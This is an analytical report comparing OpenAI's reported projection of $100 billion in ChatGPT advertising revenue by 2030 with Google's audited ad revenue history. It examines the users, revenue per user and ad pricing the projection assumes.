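# OpenAI's Projected Advertising Revenue Compared with the Advertising Histories of Google and Meta

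## What OpenAI told investors, and how advertising revenue is measured

OpenAI started showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users in February 2026. By April it was telling investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue that year, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030.

Very few companies sell that much advertising. Deborah Sophia of Reuters reported that Google's ad revenue in 2025 was $294.69 billion and Meta's was $196.18 billion. To meet the forecast, OpenAI would need an ad business about a third the size of Google's in 2025, or half the size of Meta's, within five years of selling its first ad.

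Google's and Meta's accounts show how many years each company took to grow its advertising revenue from nothing to the levels OpenAI projects, from $2.5 billion and $11 billion up to $100 billion. John Battelle, who wrote a book about Google's rise, made a similar comparison in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026). He concluded that OpenAI is not repeating that history, though it clearly hopes to.

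The other question is what share of digital advertising spending OpenAI would need in 2030 to earn $100 billion. Advertisers' budgets are finite, so if the market doesn't grow enough to supply that revenue, OpenAI would have to take sales from other companies.

### Where the figures come from

OpenAI did not publish the forecast. The five figures come from Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on one source familiar with recent presentations to investors. The Information, a technology news site, reported its own version. A summary line in Ben's Bites' *OpenAI expects ads to generate ~$2.4B in 2026 revenue* attributes that version to documents and gives its figures as about $2.4 billion in 2026, nearly $11 billion in 2027 and about $102 billion in 2030. OpenAI did not immediately answer when Reuters asked about the Axios report.

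The two versions differ by 4% in the first year and 2% in the last, possibly because of rounding or because they come from different drafts of the same slides. Two newsrooms got nearly the same numbers by different routes, so OpenAI very likely showed investors something close to them. That agreement doesn't show whether the projections will prove accurate. The Axios series has a figure for every year, so it is the baseline for comparison here, referred to as the April 2026 path.

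One reason to be wary of the forecast is that OpenAI was using it to raise money. According to Axios, the company was trying to persuade investors, and possible backers of a future stock market listing, that it has several sources of revenue that can grow along with its spending on computing. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, advised OpenAI to stop giving out long-range forecasts. He doubted that anyone could take a revenue figure for 2030 seriously, and recalled that the analyst Jim Chanos had suggested in February that OpenAI's projections were maybe "just guesses". Peers thought even the 2026 figure looked ambitious, given that the company had only begun testing ads in February.

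The legal risk of lying to investors is a good reason to trust the sales a company says it has already made. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) makes this argument about Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which published its revenue figures in its fundraising announcements. He argues that lying to people who have just invested $65 billion would be securities fraud. This risk is a much weaker reason to trust a forecast, which can be sincere and still wrong by a factor of five.

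Descriptions of the figures have also changed. In April they were called projections. By May, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) described $2.5 billion for the year and $100 billion by 2030 as the company's "goal", and The Information's *Ai Monetization* page calls the figures for the two nearer years "targets". A projection is what a company expects to happen, whereas a target is what it wants its sales staff to aim for, and managers often set targets too high on purpose. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the April 2026 figures are closer to projections or targets.

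### How fast the path climbs

The growth multiple is one year's revenue divided by the previous year's, so a multiple of 2 means that revenue doubled.

| Year | Projected ad revenue | Growth multiple | Added since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | – | – |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 | $8.5 billion |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 | $14 billion |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 | $28 billion |
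| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 | $47 billion |

The multiples shrink from year to year while the dollars grow. Nearly half of the final $100 billion arrives in the final year.

From the first figure to the last, revenue rises fortyfold. The compound annual growth rate turns that into a yearly pace: it is the constant growth that would lead from the first figure to the last. There are four steps between 2026 and 2030, so the calculation takes the fourth root of 40 and subtracts 1:

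(100 ÷ 2.5)^(1/4) − 1 = 2.515 − 1 = 1.515, or about 151% a year.

Revenue would have to multiply by two and a half every year for four years. The Information's figures, which rise from $2.4 billion to $102 billion, imply slightly faster growth of about 155% a year.

If advertising revenue grew at the average rate of 151% every year, OpenAI would sell $6.3 billion of advertising in 2027 and $15.8 billion in 2028. The April 2026 forecast has $11 billion and $25 billion in those years. Its projected growth is therefore fastest at the start, and 2027 will be the earliest serious test of the forecast.

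The result also depends heavily on the starting year, and 2026 is an awkward one because OpenAI had no ads until February 9, and then only in one country. From 2027, ad revenue would have to grow ninefold in three years, or about 109% a year, which is a fairer number to compare with the records of companies that were already selling ads all year round. If OpenAI sold only half of what it projected for 2026 and didn't lower its later projections, ad revenue would have to grow eightyfold from there to reach $100 billion, or about 199% a year.

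### Advertising's place in OpenAI's plan

OpenAI expects total revenue of $284 billion in 2030, up from $13 billion in 2025, according to The Information. Advertising would supply 36% of that, according to a summary in Ben's Bites, or about $102 billion. The remaining $182 billion or so would come from ChatGPT subscriptions, sales to businesses and everything else, and is fourteen times the company's total revenue in 2025.

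Investors had already seen the forecast that OpenAI's revenue would top $280 billion in 2030, which Ghaffary (2026) reported for Bloomberg in February in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. The Information found that OpenAI had raised its revenue outlook for the next five years by about 27%, to a total that included newer businesses such as advertising and hardware. It also found that OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion through 2030 on training and running its AI. The five figures in the April 2026 advertising projection add up to $191.5 billion. If OpenAI met all five and selling ads cost nothing, advertising would cover a little under 29% of that spending.

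OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it planned to show ads in ChatGPT, and it began testing them in the United States on February 9. So far, the ads are only for logged-in adults who use the free version or Go, the lowest-priced subscription at $8 a month. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a labeled ad that appears below the chatbot's answer when a product or service is relevant to the conversation.

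### Annual revenue and run rate

The April 2026 projections are for annual revenue, which is what the company books from selling ads in a calendar year, before paying partners their share. Google and Meta report the same kind of figure in their accounts. Young companies prefer to announce an annualized run rate, which scales revenue from a short recent period up to twelve months. Willison explains that the usual method is to multiply the latest month's revenue by 12.

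A company's run rate equals its annual revenue when sales are flat, but is much higher when sales are growing quickly. For example, a company might sell $62.5 million of advertising in the first quarter of a year and double its sales every quarter, to $125 million, $250 million and finally $500 million. In late December it could truthfully announce a run rate of $2 billion, because four quarters like the last one would bring in that much. Its revenue for the year would be $937.5 million, less than half the run rate.

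OpenAI's own finances show this kind of gap. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said annualized revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, Ghaffary reported, but the company's revenue for that year was the $13 billion mentioned above.

A run rate can also mislead when it is based on an unusual period. Willison gives the example of a business that, by one consultant's account, spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's models in a single month because it had forgotten to set usage limits. Annualizing that month would turn one customer's mistake into $6 billion of revenue. In advertising, the distortion usually comes from higher sales before Christmas. Friar gave a run rate of $3 billion for ChatGPT's ads after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day at the end of November. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that the figure had been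 $2 billion before the holidays, and a 50% increase within days is too fast to reflect growth in yearly sales.

Companies do not always disclose which period they scaled up to calculate a run rate. OpenAI announced on August 31, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), that its ads had reached a run rate of $1 billion, but it did not explain how it calculated the figure. Axios used the term "annual recurring revenue" loosely for the $100 million that the ad pilot had reached in March. The term comes from the software business, where revenue recurs because customers sign up for subscriptions, but advertisers can stop buying at any time.

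News reports often set a run rate next to an annual forecast as if one could be subtracted from the other. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* describes the August figure in its headline as bringing the 2026 target "within closer reach". That is reasonable in that the business was ten times larger than in March. But a run rate of $1 billion is about $83 million a month, so September to December would yield $333 million at that pace. To book $2.5 billion in the calendar year, OpenAI needed sales to keep rising steeply through the autumn.

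### The three factors behind advertising revenue

An advertising business has three things to multiply:

advertising revenue = users × ads shown per user × price per ad.

Suppose a service has 100 million users, shows each of them 500 ads a year, and collects an average of one cent per ad. It shows 50 billion ads a year and earns $500 million. Doubling any one of the three factors doubles the revenue. A fortyfold rise, like the one projected from 2026 to 2030, could come, for example, from twice the users, four times the ads per user and five times the price per ad (2 × 4 × 5 = 40).

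The relevant users are those who can see ads, a smaller group than the audience companies like to quote. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), subscribers to the more expensive plans and people the company believes are under 18 see no ads, and anyone on the free tier can opt out in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

How many ads each user sees depends on how much time people spend with the product and how many ads the company is willing to show them. OpenAI has limited both to some extent. It keeps ads away from conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and in January it promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Social networks have earned much of their money by optimizing for time spent. If OpenAI keeps to these rules through 2030, more of the growth will have to come from the other two factors.

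Price is the least visible of the three factors because advertisers often don't pay per ad shown. Many pay only when somebody clicks, or bid for a particular result such as a purchase. According to OpenAI, these two kinds of campaign made up the majority on ChatGPT by August. The formula still works once these payments are converted to a price per ad shown. If an advertiser pays $2 per click and one person in a hundred clicks, each ad shown earns two cents. If the ads become more relevant and two people in a hundred click, each ad shown earns four cents, while the advertiser still pays $2 per click. Much of the optimism about chatbot advertising comes from the prospect of a higher price per ad shown. Google and Meta have to infer much of what their users want, whereas people often tell a chatbot directly, and Axios reported that this could make its ads unusually lucrative.

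The forecast includes 2.75 billion weekly users of OpenAI's products by 2030. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion in August 2026. The audience would therefore less than triple while advertising revenue rose fortyfold, so OpenAI would have to earn far more from each user.

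## The users and revenue per user that the forecast assumes

The forecast assumes 2.75 billion weekly users. It also assumes advertising revenue per user of $3.50 in 2026, $12 in 2027 and nearly $60 in 2030, according to Drecksler (2026) in *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030*. Drecksler writes an e-commerce newsletter and doesn't name a source for these figures. However, *How can ChatGPT reach $100BN in advertising revenue?*, published by the mobile advertising site Mobile Dev Memo, cites reporting on OpenAI's fundraising for the same $3.50 and $60 figures.

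These inputs don't match. Revenue of $100 billion from 2.75 billion weekly users would be about $36 per user, while $60 per user would produce $165 billion. Dividing each year's revenue by its revenue per user gives the implied number of users. The table uses The Information's version of the revenue forecast because Drecksler gives the per-user figures alongside it.

| Year | Projected ad revenue | Ad revenue per user | Implied number of users |
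|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.4 billion | $3.50 | about 690 million |
| 2027 | nearly $11 billion | $12 | about 920 million |
| 2030 | $102 billion | nearly $60 | about 1.7 billion |

The most likely explanation is that the per-user figures count only people who see ads. This is an inference, since OpenAI hasn't published its definition, but the rules for who sees ads account for most of the difference. ARY News' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* describes an earlier forecast in which OpenAI expected 8.5% of its weekly users to pay for a subscription in 2030. The same share of 2.75 billion is about 230 million people, and most kinds of subscription have no ads. Mobile Dev Memo puts the share of free and Go users in the United States who are eligible to see ads at roughly 85%. Subtracting the subscribers and then 15% of everyone else leaves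 2.1 billion people, still 400 million more than the per-user figures imply. Countries without ads could account for some of the remainder. Timing could too, because if ChatGPT is still growing, its average audience over 2030 will be smaller than its audience at the end of the year.

On this reading, the number of people who see ads grows 2.5-fold between 2026 and 2030, while revenue per user grows 17-fold, which means doubling every year for four years. Revenue per user starts low partly because ads launched in only one country, so some of the early growth should come from showing ads in other countries. That expansion won't be enough, because shortly after OpenAI announced its $100 million run rate, Mobile Dev Memo estimated that showing ads to every free user in the world would raise the run rate to just over $1 billion, or little more than $1 per weekly user.

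### Meta's revenue per user as a yardstick

The forecast's $60 per user is close to Meta's worldwide figure, which was $57.03 in 2025 according to Mobile Dev Memo, but the two companies count users differently. Meta divides its revenue by the number of people who use at least one of its apps on a given day, whereas OpenAI usually counts people who use its products at least once a week. A daily count is smaller than a weekly one, so dividing by it gives a higher revenue per user.

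The Decoder, a technology news site, reported an earlier OpenAI forecast of 2 billion weekly users and 900 million daily users in 2030, so daily users would equal 45% of weekly users. If that ratio held for 2.75 billion weekly users, OpenAI would have roughly 1.24 billion daily users and would need about $81 from each to reach $100 billion. That is over 40% more than Meta earned per daily user in 2025.

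Meta's average also combines regions where revenue per user differs widely. In the fourth quarter of 2023, the last for which Meta published regional figures, Facebook brought in $68.44 per monthly user in the United States and Canada, $23.14 in Europe, $5.52 in Asia-Pacific and $4.50 in the rest of the world. A user in the United States or Canada brought in about twelve times as much as one in Asia-Pacific because advertisers pay more to reach people who have more to spend.

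This matters for a service that is still growing. Suppose a company has 300 million users in rich countries, who bring in $100 each, and 700 million elsewhere, who bring in $10 each. Its revenue is $37 billion, an average of $37 per user. If it adds a billion users outside the rich countries, its audience doubles, but its revenue rises only to $47 billion and its average falls to $23.50. To bring the average back to $37 while users elsewhere still bring in $10 each, it would have to raise revenue per user in the rich countries to $190.

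Mobile Dev Memo estimates that about 15% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States. It assumes that by 2030 the United States and Canada together will have 10% of users, Europe 20%, Asia-Pacific 42% and the rest of the world 28%. With that mix, and if revenue per user varied between regions as Facebook's did in the last quarter of 2023, an average of $60 per user per year would require about $273 from each user in the United States and Canada, $92 in Europe, $22 in Asia-Pacific and $18 elsewhere. Each figure is about four times what Facebook earned per user in that quarter, which included the holiday season, so OpenAI would have to earn as much per user all year, in every region, as Facebook did at its seasonal peak.

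### How fast ChatGPT's audience is growing

The forecast's number of users is easier to reach than its revenue per user. OpenAI announced more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. In late July, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reported from internal company data that ChatGPT was close to a billion. A day later, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported the company's confirmation. The total was 1.2 billion by September 29, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

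If ChatGPT ends 2026 at about that level, it has four years to reach 2.75 billion:

(2.75 ÷ 1.2)^(1/4) − 1 = 0.23, or about 23% a year.

If OpenAI means to have 2.75 billion users by the start of 2030 rather than the end, its audience must grow by about 32% a year. ChatGPT's audience grew by a third between February and September 2026 alone, so neither rate is far-fetched. But growth may have slowed since. In early December OpenAI still put its audience at more than 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. The slowdown isn't certain, because a figure this round could leave out tens of millions of new users.

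According to the same item, more than 100 million of those users pay. That is already about 8% of the total, close to the share OpenAI had forecast for 2030. More subscriptions are good for OpenAI's total revenue, but new subscribers stop seeing ads unless they choose Go.

The forecast's 2.75 billion weekly users would be more than half of the roughly 5 billion people who use the internet outside China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. Other companies have reached that share. cafetechinenglish points out in *OpenAI’s ambitious (and unrealistic?) advertising targets* that the forecast would put ChatGPT on a par with Facebook or Instagram, both of which China also blocks. But most of the people ChatGPT has yet to reach live outside North America and Europe, so they would add much less revenue than the same number of users in those regions would.

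adsn, an advertising newsletter, worked out what a smaller audience would do to the forecast. It put the realistic ceiling for ad revenue at $60 billion to $75 billion if ChatGPT reached only 1.5 billion weekly users. Cutting revenue in proportion to users would give $55 billion. The newsletter's higher range makes sense if the missing users are mostly people in poorer countries.

The weekly figure also may not match the number of people who use ChatGPT. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers, who counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, the small file a website stores to recognize a returning visitor. A person with two accounts could count twice, as could someone who visited from a phone and a laptop without logging in. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large the overcount is,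 or whether the company still counts this way. Duplicates matter for advertising because a shopper with two accounts has only one budget, and visitors who haven't logged in don't see ads.

### What stated intentions are worth to advertisers

Most of the growth has to come from revenue per user. The main argument that revenue per user can rise enough is that people tell a chatbot what they want. OpenAI tells advertisers that its users explain what they are trying to accomplish, what matters to them and what constraints they face. For example, someone might ask for a laptop under $900 that can edit video and fit in a small bag. A retailer that sells one has a better chance of making a sale to that person than to someone who typed "best laptop" into a search engine, so it can afford to pay more for the click.

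People use ChatGPT for many things that have nothing to do with shopping. Dave Dugan, OpenAI's head of ad sales, told reporters in June that around 20% of the questions people ask have direct commercial intent, according to AdExchanger's *At its first ever Cannes*. He argued that a broader set of questions has commercial potential, and gave the example of a parent who asks when to take the family to the Alps and isn't buying anything yet but may soon need a hotel.

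Research on actual conversations points to a much smaller share. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presents a study of 1.5 million conversations by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard. Only 2.1% of messages were classified as being about products to buy. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up nearly 80% of use. Seeking information includes product searches, along with questions about people, current events and recipes, according to a passage quoted by National Review.

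Some of the gap between 2.1% and 20% comes from differing definitions. The study counts a question about a leaking tap as practical guidance, but a plumber would want to advertise next to the answer. The study also covers a period before OpenAI sold ads, and ChatGPT's shopping features have improved since. But Dugan's job is to sell the ads, and he didn't explain how OpenAI arrived at 20%.

By a rough calculation, the price OpenAI would need to charge per ad depends heavily on the share of messages that are suitable for ads. The study counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 1,340 a year from each user. If 20% were commercial and each came with one ad, a user would see about 270 ads a year. OpenAI's reported price early in the pilot was $60 per thousand ads shown, or 6 cents each, which would yield about $16 a year per user. To earn $60 a year per user,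 OpenAI would have to charge about 22 cents per ad. If only 2.1% of messages were suitable, it would have to charge more than $2 per ad.

Even the 6 cents was a high price. According to cafetechinenglish, streaming services charge less, and some advertisers reported that fewer than one person in a hundred clicked. In Mobile Dev Memo's view, OpenAI almost certainly couldn't have kept charging that much with many more ads to sell.

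Revenue per user could also rise if people send far more messages, or if OpenAI shows ads in conversations that have no commercial purpose, much as Meta puts ads between photos of friends. But those ads would lack the advantage of matching something the user has said they want. Mobile Dev Memo expects the growth to come instead from software that learns which users are likely to buy, with advertisers paying for results. It considers the $60 target formidable but attainable, partly because OpenAI has hired many people from Meta.

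Showing more ads could also drive away some of the users OpenAI is counting on. EMARKETER's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year* cites an Ipsos survey in which 63% of consumers agreed that ads make them trust AI answers less, and 24% disagreed. It adds that other studies suggest ads won't change people's habits. Survey answers about ads are a poor guide to what people do, since people can complain about Instagram and still use it.

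### OpenAI's forecasting record

OpenAI has no earlier ad forecasts to check, but it has forecast its total revenue and its users before, and its record on revenue was good until the end of 2025. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, a major OpenAI investor, said in autumn 2025 that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan he had seen (Ma, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*, 2025). OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $20 billion in 2025, in line with expectations and up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier (Free Malaysia Today, *OpenAI forecasts revenue to surpass US$280bil by 2030*, 2026).

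Success seems to have made OpenAI bolder. In 2024 it predicted total revenue of $100 billion by 2029. When an interviewer suggested in 2025 that it might pass that in 2028 or 2029, its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "How about '27?" The forecast for weekly users in 2030 also rose, from 2 billion to 2.6 billion and then to 2.75 billion.

OpenAI's record since then is worse. Hess reported that OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It was about seven months late. In April 2026, the month the ad forecast leaked, the Wall Street Journal reported that slower user growth had led OpenAI to miss revenue goals. *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the fair objection that the Journal's report left unclear how much OpenAI had missed by, and whether it had missed its own projections or more aggressive stretch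 targets. Munster is hardly neutral, since his investment firm owns a stake in OpenAI.

In its latest miss, OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly 20% below its internal expectations, according to the Journal's anonymous sources, cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. This implies that the company expected something like $62 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters before it stalled. The sources blamed the stall partly on a poorly received new model, GPT-6.2, which has little to do with advertising. OpenAI told Forlini that its ad business was "scaling rapidly".

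OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion is still two and a half times what it was a year earlier, but the company had recently expected to grow even faster. Modest errors in the growth rate compound in a forecast that runs to 2030. If OpenAI earned its $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 but each later growth multiple was 20% below the forecast, ad revenue in 2030 would be $41 billion. If each multiple was 20% above it, ad revenue would be $207 billion. That fivefold range is a good reason to take seriously Chanos's suggestion that the company's projections may be guesses. adsn goes further and argues that the figure of 2.75 billion users is a device to make OpenAI's staff reorganize their priorities around ads, not a forecast.

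If the inference about who sees ads is right, OpenAI can sell $100 billion of advertising in 2030 only if about 1.7 billion people see ads and each brings in about $60 a year. If the audience reaches that size but each person brings in only $30, OpenAI will earn $51 billion, about what it projected for 2029. If the audience is also half the expected size, it will earn about $25 billion, its projection for 2028. The forecast contains no evidence about which of these outcomes is most likely. The best available evidence is how fast other advertising businesses have grown.

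## Google's advertising revenue in its accounts, 2001 to 2026

Google first earned money from advertising in 2000, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed for its 2004 stock market listing. The table shows ad revenue before payments to partners. The figures for the earliest years, starting in 2001, come from the listing documents. Later figures come from the annual reports of Google and, from 2015, its parent company, Alphabet, except the 2025 figure, which Sophia reported for Reuters.

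| Year | Ad revenue ($ billion) | Growth multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.07 | – |
| 2002 | 0.41 | 6.1 |
| 2003 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 2004 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 2005 | 6.1 | 1.93 |
| 2006 | 10.5 | 1.73 |
| 2007 | 16.4 | 1.56 |
| 2008 | 21.1 | 1.29 |
| 2009 | 22.9 | 1.08 |
| 2010 | 28.2 | 1.23 |
| 2011 | 36.5 | 1.29 |
| 2012 | 43.7 | 1.20 |
| 2013 | 51.1 | 1.17 |
| 2014 | 59.6 | 1.17 |
| 2015 | 67.4 | 1.13 |
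| 2016 | 79.4 | 1.18 |
| 2017 | 95.4 | 1.20 |
| 2018 | 116.3 | 1.22 |
| 2019 | 134.8 | 1.16 |
| 2020 | 146.9 | 1.09 |
| 2021 | 209.5 | 1.43 |
| 2022 | 224.5 | 1.07 |
| 2023 | 237.9 | 1.06 |
| 2024 | 264.6 | 1.11 |
| 2025 | 294.7 | 1.11 |

Google and Alphabet later moved small amounts between revenue categories, so their advertising figures for a few years, including 2013, 2017 and 2018, differ by up to about 1% from one report to another.

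Ad revenue more than doubled every year until 2004 and nearly doubled in 2005. Battelle calculated in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* that Google's total revenue, almost all of it from ads, grew by more than 70% a year from 2003 to 2008. Since 2011, ad revenue has grown by more than a quarter only in 2021.

Outside auditors check the annual figures, which makes them much firmer evidence than a forecast or a run rate. Google's *Form S-1* (2004), the first version of its prospectus, disclosed that after the 2002 audit the auditors had asked the company to restrict employees' access to its advertising system and to automate more of its financial processes. But auditors don't audit management's explanations of why revenue grew, which supply much of the evidence about causes.

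### AdWords and the switch to paying per click

In October 2000 Google launched AdWords, a self-service system that let businesses buy short text ads next to the results for search words they chose. At first Google charged for every thousand times it showed an ad. Sales were only $67 million in 2001.

Early in 2002 Google began charging advertisers only when somebody clicked on an ad, and its ad revenue that year was six times as high as in 2001. Google told investors that the new pricing had brought in many more advertisers, and that growth in 2002 and 2003 came mainly from more clicks and more ads shown rather than higher fees.

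Paying per click appeals to small businesses because they don't risk money on ads that nobody notices. Google (2003) promised advertisers on its website that they could set a daily budget and would pay only for clicks. Customers could sign up without meeting a salesperson, so Google could serve many of them with few staff. It had 1,628 employees at the end of 2003, and no advertiser supplied more than 3% of its revenue.

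GoTo.com, a rival later renamed Overture, began running pay-per-click auctions in 1998, before Google did, and gave the top position to the highest bidder. Google's important change was to take account of how likely people were to click on each ad.

Suppose three shops want to advertise to people who search for "tent", and the page has room for one ad. Each shop states the most it will pay for a click. Google predicts how often people will click each shop's ad and multiplies the two numbers to get the ad's score.

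| Shop | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score (bid × click rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 2% | 4 cents |
| B | $1.20 | 5% | 6 cents |
| C | $1.00 | 3% | 3 cents |

Shop B has the highest score and gets the space, although A bid more per click. B pays the lowest price that would still have matched A's score of 4 cents, rather than its full bid. B's click rate is 5%, so that price is 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 cents, which B owes only if somebody clicks. If the page had room for a second ad, A would get that space and pay just enough to match C's score of 3 cents, which is 3 ÷ 0.02 = 150 cents, or $1.50 per click.

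With one ad space and a thousand searches, B's ad should get 50 clicks and earn Google $40. If the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, A's ad would get 20 clicks at $1.20 each and earn $24. Google earns more in this example by showing the ad that more people click, which is also better for the people searching.

The real auction has more rules. In 2004 Google charged at least 5 cents a click. It later began judging the quality of each ad and the page it leads to, and many advertisers now let Google's software choose their bids. But the basic calculation still shows how Google could raise its revenue without showing more ads, because each improvement in its predictions made the same space on the page more valuable. Google had years of clicks to learn from, while OpenAI has only begun to collect them.

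### Ads on other companies' sites

In early 2002 Google also began supplying ads to other companies' search pages through AdSense for search. A year later it launched AdSense for content, which places ads on ordinary web pages and matches them to the text. Publishers get most of what advertisers pay, and Google keeps the rest.

Google calls its payments to partners "traffic acquisition costs". It pays websites in its network a share of the revenue from ads on their pages. It also pays browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers for sending it searches, usually by making Google the default search engine. Google paid Apple $20 billion for such searches in 2022, according to court documents from the US government's antitrust case against Google.

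To win partners early on, Google guaranteed some of them a minimum payment, whatever the ads earned. At the end of 2003 these guarantees totaled $527 million, more than half of the revenue Google had kept that year after paying partners. Five partners accounted for 70% of that total, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google IPO To Happen, Files For Public Offering*. The guarantees cost Google $22.5 million in 2003 because some partners' ads earned less than promised. That was a small cost for access to the partners' visitors, but it would have been much larger if the ads had earned very little.

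Google's revenue in these years depends heavily on whether it includes partners' share of the money from ads. The April 2004 prospectus left out most of that share and put 2003 ad revenue at $917 million. Google soon switched to counting everything advertisers paid, which raised the 2003 figure to $1.42 billion. The switch also raised ad revenue growth for 2003 from 2.9-fold to 3.5-fold, because partner sites were growing faster than Google's own.

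Total revenue for the first quarter of 2004 changed just as much, from $390 million in the prospectus to $652 million under the method used in Google's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for the period to June. A growth rate calculated from a figure in one document and a figure in the other will therefore be wrong.

Partners now get a smaller share of ad revenue, as the annual reports show:

| Year | Ad revenue ($ billion) | Paid to partners ($ billion) | Left for Google ($ billion) | Partners' share |
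|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 39% |
| 2010 | 28.2 | 7.3 | 20.9 | 26% |
| 2018 | 116.3 | 26.7 | 89.6 | 23% |
| 2024 | 264.6 | 54.9 | 209.7 | 21% |

The share fell mostly because ad revenue from Google's own pages grew faster than ad revenue from its partners' sites. Partners' sites supplied about half of Google's ad revenue in 2004. By the third quarter of 2026 they supplied 9%, based on the breakdown in *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026), a report on the results by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

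OpenAI sells ads only on its own product, so for now it has no publishers to share the revenue with. It therefore keeps more of each ad dollar than Google did in 2004, when 39 cents of each dollar went to partners. The fairest comparison is arguably with Google's ad revenue after those payments. Deducting them makes Google's early revenue much smaller, but Google grew so quickly that the deduction delays when it reached each level in OpenAI's forecast by a year at most.

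OpenAI may later have these costs too. If it pays phone or browser makers to offer ChatGPT to their customers, as Google pays Apple, it will keep less of each dollar of advertising revenue it forecasts.

### YouTube, DoubleClick and mobile search

By 2006 Google's ad revenue had passed $10 billion, nearly all of it from text ads. Google expanded into other kinds of advertising through acquisitions. It bought the video site YouTube that year for $1.65 billion in stock, and in 2008 it completed the purchase of DoubleClick, whose software places picture ads on websites, for about $3.1 billion.

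Neither purchase prevented growth from slowing. YouTube took a long time to earn much, even though Google had the most successful sales operation on the internet. Alphabet first published YouTube's ad revenue in early 2020, and the figure for 2019 was $15.1 billion, or 11% of Google's ad revenue. YouTube said in 2019 that more than 2 billion logged-in people used it every month, so it earned around $7.50 for each of them, 13 years after the purchase. OpenAI forecasts that ChatGPT will earn eight times as much per user in its fifth year of selling ads, though that figure probably counts only people who see ads.

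Search on mobile phones contributed more. People search on their phones at moments when they wouldn't have opened a computer, including when they are near a shop. Google had prepared for this by giving phone makers its Android operating system for free from 2008. Clicks on phones were cheaper than clicks on computers, so the average price of a click fell in the first half of the 2010s, but the number of clicks rose faster than the price fell.

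Alphabet's annual reports list mobile search as a main reason for growth in the years when ad revenue rose from $67 billion to $116 billion. The reports don't separate phone revenue from computer revenue, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the increase came from phones. Some of the searches made on phones would have been made on a computer anyway.

This history is relevant to OpenAI because Google needed several new sources of revenue to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion. Revenue from the 2002 search auction would probably have stalled well short of $100 billion if people had kept searching only from their desks.

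### The slow years and the latest quarters

Google's ad revenue has never fallen over a full year. Its growth slowed from 29% in 2008 to 8% in 2009, because businesses cut their advertising in the recession that followed the financial crisis.

The pandemic caused a shorter dip. In the second quarter of 2020, ad revenue fell from a year earlier for the first time, as travel companies and others stopped advertising. Then online shopping boomed, advertisers returned, and ad revenue rose 43% in 2021. Growth in 2022 looked weak by comparison. Inflation and rising interest rates also made advertisers cautious, and a strong dollar reduced the value of sales abroad. RTTNews reported that ad revenue in the third quarter of 2022 was $54.5 billion, only slightly above the $53.1 billion of a year earlier, and that YouTube's ad revenue fell. Annual growth slowed further in 2023, to 6%.

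A recession can therefore eliminate most of a year's growth even at a company that advertisers consider essential. OpenAI's forecast includes no slow year. New businesses have some protection because they can keep winning their first customers while existing ones cut back. But Google had been selling ads for nine years when it faced its first recession of this kind, so its record offers little evidence of how a severe downturn affects an ad business in its second or third year.

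Growth picked up again in early 2026. In the first quarter, search revenue rose 19% and YouTube ad revenue 11%, according to Alphabet (2026), which implies total ad revenue of about $77 billion. The total was $81.6 billion in the second quarter, up 14%, according to PPC Land, and $82.0 billion in the third, up 11%, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). If ad revenue grows as fast in the fourth quarter as in the third, Google will sell around $330 billion of advertising in 2026.

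People clicked on Google's search ads 8% more often in the third quarter than a year earlier, and the average click cost 4% more (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). Together, these increases imply growth of about 12% (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.12), which matches the rise in search revenue to $63.35 billion reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo notes that auditors haven't checked the quarterly accounts, so these figures are a little less reliable than the annual ones.

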